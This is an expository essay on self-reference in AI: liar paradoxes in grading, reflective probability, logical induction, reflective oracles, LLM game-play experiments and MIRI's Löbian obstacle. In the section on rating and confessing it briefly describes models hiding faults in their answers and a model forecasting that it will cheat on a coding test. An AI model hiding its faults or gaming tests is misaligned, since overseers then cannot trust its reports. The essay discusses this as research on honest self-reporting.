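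If the grader leaves a "no" unmarked, the answer is true, because nobody has marked it correct, but it earns no reward. What training teaches therefore depends on how the grader treats undecidable cases. A lenient grader marks them all correct and so rewards a "no" that is false, while a strict one marks them incorrect and gives no reward to a "no" that is true.

Adding a second grader avoids this difficulty, because it can judge whether the answer was true after the first grader has marked it. This is Tarski's remedy applied to graders instead of languages, and it has the same limit, since someone can always ask about the second grader's mark. Designers can more easily leave such questions out of training, and they lose almost nothing by doing so.

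### A probability below 30%

A system can also judge an answer by giving it a probability. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, considers the statement G, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the system gives G a probability below 0.3, G is true and should have had probability 1. If the system gives it 0.3 or more, G is false and should have had probability 0. No probability is self-consistent because the reaction function drops from 1 to 0 at 0.3, much as it did in the example of the bridge with the sudden lorry ban.

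On the bridge, a solution returned when the official slightly misread the forecast. The same thing happens if a system slightly misreads its own probability. Suppose the misreading is equally likely to be anything between −w and +w. The chance that the system reads its probability p as below 0.3 is then (0.3 + w − p)/2w, for p within w of 0.3, and this equals p when

p = (0.3 + w)/(1 + 2w).

That is 0.318 for w = 0.05 and 0.302 for w = 0.005, and it approaches 0.3 as the misreading shrinks to nothing.

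Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to keep the solution while making the misreading smaller than any positive number. They worked on the problem at a workshop of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hoping to design AI systems that could trust their successors. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) contrasts their result, that a language can contain its own "subjective probability" function, with Tarski's theorem that it can't contain its own truth predicate.

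P(S) is the probability that the system gives to a sentence S. The system's language has a symbol for P, so the system can also give probabilities to sentences such as "P(⌜S⌝) < 0.3", where ⌜S⌝ is again the number of S. Ideally the system would be certain of the exact value of every P(S), but G makes that impossible. If P(G) were 0.3 and the system were certain of it, the system would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0, not 0.3.

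The 2013 *reflection principle* asks for slightly less. For every sentence S and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(S) < b, then P(a < P(⌜S⌝) < b) = 1.

Whenever the system's probability for S lies strictly between two numbers, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it lies between them. This determines P(G).

- Suppose P(G) is below 0.3. Then the system is certain that it is below 0.3. That is what G states, so P(G) = 1, which contradicts the assumption.
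- Suppose P(G) is above 0.3. Then the system is certain that it is above 0.3, and so certain that G is false. Then P(G) = 0, another contradiction.
- So P(G) is exactly 0.3. The principle now makes the system certain that its probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or within any other margin, but never which side of 0.3 it is on.

The system assigns a 30% chance that its own probability is slightly below 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is 0.3 or slightly above. It can know its own probabilities to any precision, but not exactly. A comment under Yudkowsky's post compares this to ordinary programming, where it is unwise to test whether two decimal numbers are exactly equal.

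A second drawback is that the proof gives no method of computing the probabilities. It uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a generalization of Brouwer's, to show that at least one coherent way of assigning them satisfies the principle.

The result also guarantees consistency but not truth. G is false, because 0.3 is not less than 0.3, and an outside observer who knew the system's exact probability could tell. The system still has 30% confidence in G.

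The missing precision is harmless for most purposes, but one reader of the post found a case in which it might lead to a bad decision. If the threshold in G is changed to 0.1, then P(G) = 0.1. Suppose a system can take either 5 points for certain or a bet that pays 10 points if G is false and nothing if it is true. The bet looks worth 9 points. Yet the reflection principle seems to allow the system to be certain it will take the 5 points, because it believes that G would probably be true if it took the bet, which it considers almost impossible. The principle constrains a system's beliefs about its own probabilities, but puts little constraint on its beliefs about what would follow from an action it is sure it won't take.

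The solution isn't available to a system that has to print its probability, because anyone can read the printed digits exactly, which leaves no imprecision to exploit. For example, the system might be asked, "Will the probability you print in this reply be below 30%?" Its lowest possible Brier penalty is 0.09, for printing 0.30. If it faced many such questions, it could print 0.30 seven times in ten and 0.29 the rest of the time. The answer would then be yes three times in ten, so its numbers would nearly match the outcomes on average, but its average penalty would rise to about 0.21.

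### Prices that settle near the threshold

Three years later, MIRI researchers found a method that a computer can carry out and that handles such sentences in much the same way. The algorithm, described in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), gives probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language and revises them every day as it proves more theorems. The paper treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. A *logical inductor* is any sequence of such prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit, meaning that no such strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

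The sentence "On day n, the price of this sentence is below 30 cents" has a separate version for each day. If the price on day n were clearly below 30 cents, a share in that day's sentence would pay a dollar, so traders would buy it and push the price up. If the price were clearly above 30 cents, the share would be worthless, so they would sell. Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so buying and selling can balance at some price. They prove that this price approaches 30 cents as n increases.

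They compare this with a friend who has a very precise brain scanner and asks how likely you think it is that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim" at ten tomorrow morning. If you become confident that the claim is true, it becomes false, and if you become confident that it is false, it becomes true. Your confidence ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it above or below.

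This improves on the 2013 result in one respect. Each day's sentence becomes an ordinary claim about a past price, which anyone with enough computing power can check. The share of these sentences that turn out true repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 30%, so the prices are right on average even though each one is wrong about its own sentence.

Logical inductors also learn to describe their own probabilities, again with some imprecision. An inductor learns to judge correctly, and with near certainty, whether today's probability for a sentence lies between a and b, unless that probability is too close to a or b. The margins around a and b shrink over time but never have to reach zero.

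A similar allowance lets an inductor trust its future judgement. Roughly, on the supposition that it will later give a claim more than 95%, it already gives the claim at least 95%. With a sharp cut-off, this would fail for a claim such as "My later probability for this claim will be below one half." If the later probability is one half or more, the claim is false, and the inductor can already work this out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use a gradual cut-off, which lets the inductor trust its later self in general and still expect it to be wrong about paradoxes.

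These results do not yet give a usable system. The guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "ultimately impractical". One could set every probability on day 23 to zero, and the sequence would still count as a logical inductor. A user therefore can't learn from the theorem how far to trust the probabilities on any given day.

### What better methods can't remove

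*Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) shows how little a better theory could do to give a system exact knowledge of its own certainties. The paper's probabilities are *type-free*, meaning they apply to sentences that themselves mention probability. It starts from the usual laws of probability and a rule that the system gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove. Suppose we add the axiom that if the system is certain of something, it is certain that it is certain. Let λ be the sentence "My probability for λ is not 1."

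1. Suppose the system gives λ probability 1. By the new axiom, it is certain that it does. But then it is certain that λ is false, so it gives λ probability 0. It follows that the system doesn't give λ probability 1.
2. That conclusion is λ itself, and the system has just proved it. By the rule about proofs, it gives λ probability 1, which is a contradiction.

The opposite axiom, that a system which isn't certain of something is certain that it isn't certain of it, also fails. But a system can consistently adopt the axiom that if it is certain that it is certain of something, then it is certain of it.

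The 2013 result doesn't contradict any of this. It proves that the reflection principle can be true of a system, but not that the system can take the principle as an axiom. However, by the same reasoning as for G, a system that satisfies the principle must give λ probability 1. The system is then completely but wrongly certain that it gives λ a probability below 1.

Another response is to leave some probabilities open. *How to express self-referential probability* adapts Kripke's construction to probability, and for some sentences its rules establish only that the probability is between 0 and 1. Giving that full range is much like refusing to answer, since it avoids a false number but doesn't provide a useful estimate.

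Computability sets a separate limit. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can compute probabilities that obey the usual laws and give probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic. With such a program, we could go through all sentences in order and accept either each sentence or its negation, choosing one that has positive probability together with the sentences already accepted. This would produce a complete and consistent list that includes every theorem, which Gödel's work implies no program can do.

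Logical induction doesn't violate the theorem. Its probabilities on any one day are computable, but they don't yet respect every theorem, and no program can compute the limit they approach. Mercier and colleagues consider probabilities useless to finite reasoners if a program can only approach them and the remaining error is never known. That seems too harsh for logical induction, which learns patterns along the way, though it too lacks a good bound on its error at a given time.

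An AI system that rates its answers doesn't need to know every theorem, and it rarely matters whether its confidence is 0.3 or 0.3000001. The exact value matters when a question is about something that switches at a precise threshold.

### Rating and confessing

Most self-assessment in practice contains no loop. When a model solves an arithmetic problem and then rates its solution, the rating doesn't affect whether the solution is right. The outputs form levels like Tarski's, with the solution at the bottom, the rating above it and any review of the rating above that. No loop can form as long as each output makes claims only about earlier ones, even if the same model writes them all.

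This prevents paradox but not ordinary mistakes. A model that got a fact wrong in its answer may get it wrong again when it rates that answer, and the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested were too confident in their answers.

In 2025 OpenAI described a method of training models to report their own faults. After answering, the model writes a *confession*, a separate report on whether the answer followed the instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 this way and found that its confessions often reported faults hidden in its answers and became modestly more honest with training.

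Rewarding the answer and the confession separately gives the model less reason to hide its faults. It also removes an incentive to give answers whose faults are easy to describe, which the model would have if the confession's reward also counted toward the answer. A similar incentive led the startup's oracle to prefer a predictable failure.

A loop can still return if a confession makes claims about itself. Suppose a cautious model ends its report with "At least one statement in this report is false." If another statement in the report is false, the warning is true. The warning is paradoxical only if all the others are true, because then it is true exactly when it is false, like Moore's reply to Russell. "At least one statement above is false" avoids the paradox because it doesn't refer to itself.

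Two outputs can also form a loop. Suppose the answer is "My confession about this answer will be false" and the confession is "The answer was true." This is the case of Max and Agnes again, and the order of writing no longer helps because the earlier output is about the later one. A model is unlikely to write such a pair by accident, and a grader could ignore claims about the confession.

The feedback loop most likely to matter arises when developers act on a model's reports about itself. If a model forecasts that it will cheat on next week's coding test, developers may retrain it so that it doesn't, which makes the forecast false. A confession about a past answer avoids this problem because later training can't change what the model did. For future behavior, the model can instead report what it would do without further training.

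### Self-reference or the cost of computing

Two papers from 2026 argue for more general limits on how far an AI system can verify itself. We can test whether self-reference causes these limits by giving the same task to an outsider. An outsider can easily answer a liar question about another system. If the outsider finds the task just as hard as the system does, something other than self-reference makes it hard.

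*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) treats the reasoning part of an AI system as a consistent formal theory T that includes some arithmetic. One of the limits it discusses comes from a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. For any sentence S, if T proves "If T proves S, then S", then T also proves S. A theory that proved this conditional for every S would therefore prove every S, including 0 = 1. So a consistent theory can't certify in advance that everything it proves is true.

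In this case, a stronger theory can do what T can't and prove that all of T's theorems are true, but it can't prove the same about its own theorems. The barrier therefore does come from self-reference. It only prevents T from proving that all its theorems are true, and T can still check any particular proof line by line. The barrier also applies only to consistent theories, so it doesn't apply to a language model that sometimes contradicts itself. The theorem is more relevant to a system designed to act only on what it can prove.

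Majumdar also concludes that every such system leaves some logical question unsolved, but the argument has a gap. Majumdar shows that T can neither prove nor refute a certain sentence, and infers that the system can't solve the question by any means. That would follow only if the system had no way to answer except by proof in T. An AI that assumed T was consistent could answer correctly.

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that even a single theory can verify more about itself than most people think. Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of the whole numbers, can't prove the general sentence "No number encodes a proof of 0 = 1", unless it is inconsistent. But it can prove of each particular number that it doesn't encode such a proof. Artemov gives a procedure that constructs this proof for any given number, and proves in Peano arithmetic that the procedure always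 works. For each candidate proof, the procedure uses a definition of truth that covers only sentences up to a certain complexity. Tarski's theorem allows such partial definitions, though it rules out a single definition that covers all sentences.

Artemov counts this as a proof of consistency, because every actual proof has an ordinary number. The formal part alone is weak evidence, though, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including every sentence in the series. Artemov replies that the conviction that the theory is consistent has to come from an ordinary mathematical argument, and the formal version shows that this argument uses no assumptions from outside arithmetic.

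Artemov claims that the result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI. It does support checking outputs one at a time. But to get from "arithmetic proves each of these sentences" to "all of these sentences are true", the theory would have to prove that everything it proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out for any consistent theory of arithmetic. Logical inductors have a similar limit. They come to assign high probability to the claim that no proof up to a given enormous length contains a contradiction, but they never assign probability 1 to the claim that arithmetic is consistent.

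The second of the 2026 limits, which has a different source, concerns whether an AI system can check that it has interpreted its rules consistently (Young, 2026, *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*). In Young's example, a system must be helpful, be honest and protect privacy, and each term has two possible meanings.

| Term | One meaning | Other meaning |
|---|---|---|
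| Helpful | provide what users request | serve users' best interests |
| Honest | don't state falsehoods | actively correct misconceptions |
| Privacy | don't share data externally | don't record conversations |

Young adds two constraints. A system that provides what users request must keep a record of conversations, and one that corrects misconceptions must put users' interests ahead of their requests. Five of the eight combinations of meanings satisfy both constraints. There are 2ⁿ combinations for n ambiguous terms, and Young proves that deciding whether any combination satisfies the constraints is NP-complete. For problems of this kind, checking a proposed solution is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

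The self-reference comes from a statement that amounts to "At least one interpretation of my terms satisfies all my constraints." But none of the constraints refers to whether this statement is true. Replacing "my terms" with a list of the terms would leave the problem exactly as hard. An outsider would have to do the same search, so the obstacle is the amount of computation required. Faster computers and better search methods help with that, but not with a liar question.

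A particular system can respond very quickly to a complex set of rules and still have checked them completely, although Young suggests otherwise. A computer can check every combination of meanings for twenty ambiguous terms in moments, and many larger sets of rules have a structure that makes the search easy. Young replies that safety depends on the worst case, because attackers look for hard cases. But developers write the rules, and Young himself recommends writing them so that each settles the meaning of the next without a wide search.

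A consistent interpretation also may not be the intended one. In the example, the five consistent interpretations differ on all three terms. The constraints don't favor any of them, just as a truth objective doesn't favor either answer to a truth-teller question. If a system finds several valid interpretations of a safety-critical term, Young recommends that it stop or ask a human operator which one is meant.

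## Agents that predict one another

Two systems can create a liar problem together even if neither has one alone. The standard example is *matching pennies*, a game in which two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the evader wins if they differ.

Let a be the matcher's choice and b the evader's, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the matcher predicts the evader perfectly and responds, then a = b. If the evader predicts the matcher perfectly and responds, then b = 1 − a. Against an opponent who isn't predicting anything, either rule causes no contradiction and wins every time. Together the two rules give a = 1 − a, which is the equation of the liar question.

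If both players wanted to match, the rules would be a = b and b = a, which have two solutions. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in this position. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and a prediction of either outcome could be correct.

More computing power doesn't help in matching pennies. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) imagine that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time and access to each other's code. If each program runs the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes. They quote the economist Ken Binmore, who observed in 1987 that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while taking part in the game.

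### What one half tells the answerer

Game theory resolves the cycle by letting players randomise. Suppose the evader plays heads with probability q. The matcher then wins with probability q by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails, so it should play heads if q is above one half and tails if q is below. The evader does better by playing whichever side the matcher is less likely to play. If q were above one half, the matcher would always play heads, and the evader would then always play tails, which would make q zero, a contradiction. A value below one half fails in the same way. The only consistent solution is for both to play heads half the time. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

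An answerer asked what the other player will do can therefore say "heads, with probability one half" and be right about the probability. If it just says "heads" or "tails", it will be right half the time, whereas on a liar question both answers are certain to be wrong.

This works only if the coin toss is private. The evader wins every time if it can see the matcher's toss or reproduce it by running the matcher's program with the same random numbers.

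The equilibrium also doesn't determine how any particular opponent will play. When the evader plays heads half the time, the matcher does equally well by tossing a coin or by always playing heads, so the matcher has no reason to prefer the coin until the evader notices a pattern. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone whose opponent in rock, paper, scissors has usually chosen rock, and who might reasonably play paper instead of giving each option equal probability. An answerer with such evidence should predict rock.

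### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

Classical game theory assumes that players can randomise and that each player's strategy will be a best response to the others'. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted to derive both assumptions from agents that treat one another as ordinary parts of the world. They used a *reflective oracle*. An oracle here is an imaginary device that programs can consult, not an AI system.

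A program sends the oracle another program M and a number p, and the oracle answers yes or no to the question "Is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?" M may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle follows three rules.

- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any chance of a yes. Each call gets a fresh random answer.

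Let M be a liar program. It queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were above one half, 1 − x would be below one half, so the oracle would always have to answer no and x would be zero, a contradiction. If x were below one half, the oracle would always have to answer yes and x would be one, also a contradiction. So x is exactly one half, and M outputs 1 with probability one half, the only case where the oracle may randomise.

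If the liar program instead queries the oracle about 0.3, the oracle must return "yes" 70% of the time. As with the sentence G under the 2013 reflection principle, M can narrow down its own probability to any precision but never confirm that it is exactly 0.3.

A consistent oracle exists because the third rule fills in jumps like the one that made a correct forecast impossible for the bridge with the sudden lorry ban. For the liar program, the oracle's required chance of saying yes drops from 1 to 0 as x passes one half, but at exactly one half the rule permits any value in between. On a graph, these values form a vertical line that joins the two levels and crosses the diagonal at one half.

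The full proof has to do this for every question at once. Fallenstein and colleagues consider lists that give the oracle's chance of saying yes to each question and each program's chance of outputting 1. The rules determine which lists may follow from any given list. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which was also used to prove the 2013 result, guarantees that at least one list may follow from itself. Such a list describes a reflective oracle, although the proof doesn't show how to find one.

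An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let u₀ and u₁ be its expected payoffs from them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a small program E that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2,

which is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. It asks the oracle whether E's probability is greater than one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes.

In matching pennies, the matcher's payoffs are u₁ = q for heads and u₀ = 1 − q for tails, so the formula reduces to q. The matcher asks the oracle whether the evader is more likely than not to play heads, then plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. By the same calculation, the evader asks whether the matcher is more likely than not to play tails. The oracle can satisfy its rules for both questions only by answering each yes or no with equal probability. Each program makes one call to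 the oracle and stops, so neither simulates the other endlessly.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle follows its rules on the questions they ask. The agents never decide to randomise, since all the randomness comes from the oracle. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle also determines which one they play. Some reflective oracles would make both drivers keep left and others would make both keep right, and the drivers pass safely because they consult the same one.

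### Hypotheses that include one another

So far the players have known each other's programs. Players who don't must learn from experience. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who repeat a known game forever, each responding as well as possible to their beliefs. They showed in 1993 that if each player gives some positive probability to the strategies the others are using, the players learn to predict one another and end up close to a Nash equilibrium. They called that positive probability a *grain of truth*.

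The condition is hard to meet because each player chooses a strategy based on its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs must allow for strategies chosen in the same way. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about which strategies in the set the other players use.

It is easy to find a small set of strategies that contains the best response to any mixture of its members. In each round of the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The strategies "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever", one for each t, form such a set. But as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, the set loses this property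 if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Allowing every computable strategy doesn't solve the problem either, since the best response to a mixture of all of them is generally not computable, and each player would then be following a strategy that the other had ruled out.

Their solution is the set of all strategies that a program can compute using one particular reflective oracle. The set includes every ordinary computable strategy and a suitable mixture of all the strategies in the set. It also includes a best response to that mixture, because an agent can find one by using the oracle to compare actions, as in matching pennies.

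Leike and colleagues also show that a program can approximate one such oracle. The program lists all possible questions, tries rough answers to the first few, and backtracks whenever the answers break the rules. Its answers eventually settle as close as we like to the oracle's, but nobody can tell how long that will take.

Having a grain of truth does not guarantee that players approach an equilibrium if they don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe a matcher that endlessly repeats heads, heads, tails against an evader that always plays heads. The evader wins only a third of the time and could easily do better, but it starts out almost certain that any other behaviour would lead to zero reward forever, so it never tries anything else. The same belief would trap an agent that was alone in the world, so the failure is not due to circularity. The remedy is *Thompson sampling*,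 in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts on it for a while and then picks again. Agents that do this explore enough to approach an equilibrium in any computable game.

The 2016 paper said that Kalai and Lehrer's result for known games followed immediately, but didn't construct the strategies needed to prove it. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 authors, construct those strategies and show that players who care little about future rounds of matching pennies will come to play heads about half the time.

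The result appears to conflict with a theorem that Dean Foster and Peyton Young published in 2001. They add a tiny random amount to each prize. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails are exactly equally good, and after the change they almost never are. So the players don't randomise, and they either fail to predict each other or miss a chance to win. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set of games doesn't allow such arbitrary changes, and that the oracle has enough influence over the players' beliefs to make the two actions exactly equal. This answers the theorem, but the solution is delicate because it needs an exact tie and an oracle shared by all the players to maintain it. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that everyone uses the same oracle, except perhaps among members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

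*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same construction for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. If it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to do whatever it does. As with a truth-teller question, either prediction about the copy would come true if the agent acted accordingly, and the agent chooses to cooperate because it prefers that outcome. Standard game theory recommends defecting, on the grounds that one player's choice doesn't *cause* the other's. Whichever recommendation is right, mutual prediction here produces more than one consistent answer rather than none.

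### A belief that no model has room for

Reflective oracles give agents consistent probabilities for one another's actions. A result about certainties is less encouraging. Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, consider two players and the following description:

Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

To *assume* something here means to hold it as one's strongest belief, the one that implies all the others. *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (2016) examines whether Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, under the premise that Ann knows her own beliefs.

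- Suppose she does. That is exactly what she thinks Bob assumes, so she must consider his assumption correct. Then she doesn't believe it is wrong.
- Suppose she doesn't. Then what she thinks Bob assumes is false, and she knows it. So she does believe that his assumption is wrong.

The formal version concerns *belief models*, in which each possible state of Ann's mind comes with a set of Bob's states that she considers possible, and vice versa. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) defines Ann as believing a statement about Bob if it is true in every state she considers possible for him, and as assuming it if it is true in those states and no others.

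Such a model can't have enough states. If Bob has two possible states, they form three non-empty sets, so Ann needs at least three states to be able to assume each of them. But Ann's three states form seven non-empty sets, so Bob needs at least seven states, and so on. Infinite models have the same problem, because any set has more subsets than members. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that even if we count only statements in the model's own logical language, every model of this kind has a "hole", a statement that the players can think about but can't assume.

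This is consistent with the grain-of-truth result, which covers only strategies that programs with a particular oracle can compute, not every describable hypothesis. The agents in that result also hold probabilities instead of exact, all-or-nothing assumptions. The hole is only loosely related to truth. According to *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026), the version in words resembles the liar because it uses the word "wrong", while the formal version resembles Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. It is hard to think of a practical task that would require an AI system to assume the missing statement.

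### Reasoning that stops after a few steps

Real agents predict one another roughly and to a limited depth. Economists describe this with *level-k* models. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 opponent, and so on. The reasoning isn't circular, because it always stops at level 0 and gives an answer.

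When players in matching pennies try to predict each other, the choice they reach depends entirely on how many levels of reasoning they go through before stopping. If a level-0 evader plays heads, a level-1 matcher plays heads, a level-2 evader tails, a level-3 matcher tails and a level-4 evader heads again. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, argues that if a method approximates something that wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work well either. The argument has some force here, since thinking further ahead never settles the choice. But a player can settle it by flipping a private coin, which requires no reasoning about the opponent.

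Language models can follow such chains quite far. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tested four models in games where each depth of reasoning leads to a different move. In one game, two players each ask for 50 to 70 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly two points less than the opponent gets 24 extra points, and a player who asks for one less gets 8 extra. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasons, three of the models chose the right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54%. When it failed, it usually worked out the individual steps correctly but stopped one step short.

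The models did much worse in some games when they had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 earlier moves. Accuracy stayed above 80% in the game just described, but fell to between 10% and 18% in an auction and below 3% in a bargaining game. None of these errors can come from a liar cycle, because the opponent's depth was fixed in advance and every trial had one correct move.

### Models that know the odds and don't toss the coin

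Matching pennies contains a cycle, and language models play it badly. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six models a version that labelled the choices with neutral letters and varied the matcher's prize for when both players chose heads. Raising this prize shouldn't change how often the matcher plays heads, because the matcher's odds have to keep the evader indifferent between heads and tails, and the evader's prizes haven't changed. With the highest prize, models in the matcher's role chose heads in at least 95% of replies even after reasoning about the game, compared with 50% in equilibrium. Human players in an earlier experiment did so 96% of the time.

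The models' reasoning shows that the circularity didn't confuse them. Foster read a sample of replies, including 48 from three of the models. In all 48, the model worked out the equilibrium odds correctly but then argued for a single choice. One model noted that in equilibrium it would flip a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one," and chose heads.

Foster then removed the opponent, so the models only had to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, such as one third and two thirds. When the odds were uneven, they almost always picked the more likely letter. Giving them access to a random number generator nearly eliminated this error.

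| Model | Average error in stated odds, without generator | With generator | Could an opponent still profit in the game with the generator available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 points | 2.1 | not detectably |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | not detectably |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | yes |

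A failure that persists with no opponent can't be due to mutual prediction. The profits in the last column, about 4% to 14% above the opponent's equilibrium payoff, also have ordinary causes. Gemma used the generator in only 7% of its decisions when the matcher's prize was raised, and Nemotron nearly always used it, but with the wrong odds when playing the evader. These are mostly small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better.

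Always choosing heads can be reasonable in a single game against a stranger, since it is a good reply to many things the stranger might do. It becomes a weakness when opponents can learn the pattern, which they can do quickly if thousands of people delegate decisions to the same model. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that stronger models randomised more when told that uniform random play was the equilibrium, but stopped doing so against weaker opponents with predictable habits, which is often the right response to such opponents.

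*Failure to Mix* (2025) reports the best candidate for a failure caused by circularity, though circularity alone can't explain it. When the experimenters reworded a matching pennies problem, the models mostly stopped looking for the equilibrium and tried to reason about what the opponent would think they would think. Their choices became chaotic, as if the reasoning had stopped at an arbitrary depth. But the original version was nearly identical as a game and contained the same cycle, and the models handled it much better.

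A cleaner test would give a model the same prizes against two evaders, one that tosses a fair coin and one that runs a copy of the model to predict its choice. Without private randomness, the model should win half its games against the coin-tosser and none against the predictor, provided the copy reproduces its choices exactly. With a private coin, it should win half its games against either.

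## Why agent-foundations researchers worked on the problem, and how critics judged that choice

The researchers who did most to bring semantic paradox into AI safety wanted an AI that could trust its own reasoning well enough to rewrite itself, or build a successor, without losing its goals. They were not trying to build a system that answers questions truthfully. Liar sentences mattered to them because the obvious way to express an AI's trust in its own reasoning is "Whatever I prove is true."

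MIRI, which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, did most of this work. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that later reviewed the research, the institute spent several years mainly explaining the risks of advanced AI to the public. In 2013 it took the name MIRI and turned to technical research. Its programme became known as *agent foundations*, the study of idealised mathematical models of reasoning and agency.

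### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Each new agent is supposed to have the same goals. In the simplest version, an agent acts only if it can prove that the action is safe.

Suppose agent A follows this rule using a formal theory T and is deciding whether to switch on B, a faster agent that follows the same rule with the same theory.

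1. A can prove that if B takes an action, T proves the action safe, because that is B's rule.
2. To approve B, A has to get from "T proves the action safe" to "the action is safe".
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves that step for a given action only if T already proves the action safe.

So A can approve B only after proving separately that each action B might take is safe, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

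The obstacle arises even if B is no faster. Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, pointed out that it affects even a trivial change to an AI's code. The AI would like to argue that its modified self will do no harm because it will do only what it proves harmless, but this assumes that its proofs can be trusted. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay hosted on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano adds that if an agent can't trust its own reasoning, it is unclear why it should even consider its own continued existence valuable.

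An AI can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, since some theories can prove that weaker ones are reliable. But that successor can approve only a successor whose theory is weaker still. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes the result as a proof system that gets weaker each time the AI builds a new version of itself.

One workaround is to give A's theory extra layers of axioms, each adding the assumption that everything beneath it is reliable. With ten extra layers, the agents could get through ten generations before running out. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy suggested something like this in 2016, and Soares, then MIRI's executive director, agreed that it helps in a sense. But MIRI was trying to learn why the best available models of reasoning broke down when applied to themselves, not to choose a number of layers for an agent it planned to run.

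### Why a notion of truth seemed to help

T can't state "Whatever I prove is true" without a truth predicate, and by Tarski's theorem it can't define one for its own sentences. A truth predicate alone would not have been enough, because Löb's theorem also blocks the step needed for each individual action, and those steps don't mention truth. Both theorems concern exact claims that a system makes about itself, so Christiano proposed using probabilities in place of proof and truth.

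The 2013 reflection principle showed that a system could have nearly exact beliefs about its own probabilities. Researchers hoped that such a system could then reason that its confident beliefs are probably right, and so approve a successor as strong as itself.

Christiano brought the idea to a MIRI workshop, where he and three others spent a week proving that one version after another couldn't work. A promising version emerged the day after the workshop was due to end. Yudkowsky thought they would have stopped at a few impossibility results if they hadn't wanted a self-modifying AI, and he took this as evidence that the goal was good for mathematics.

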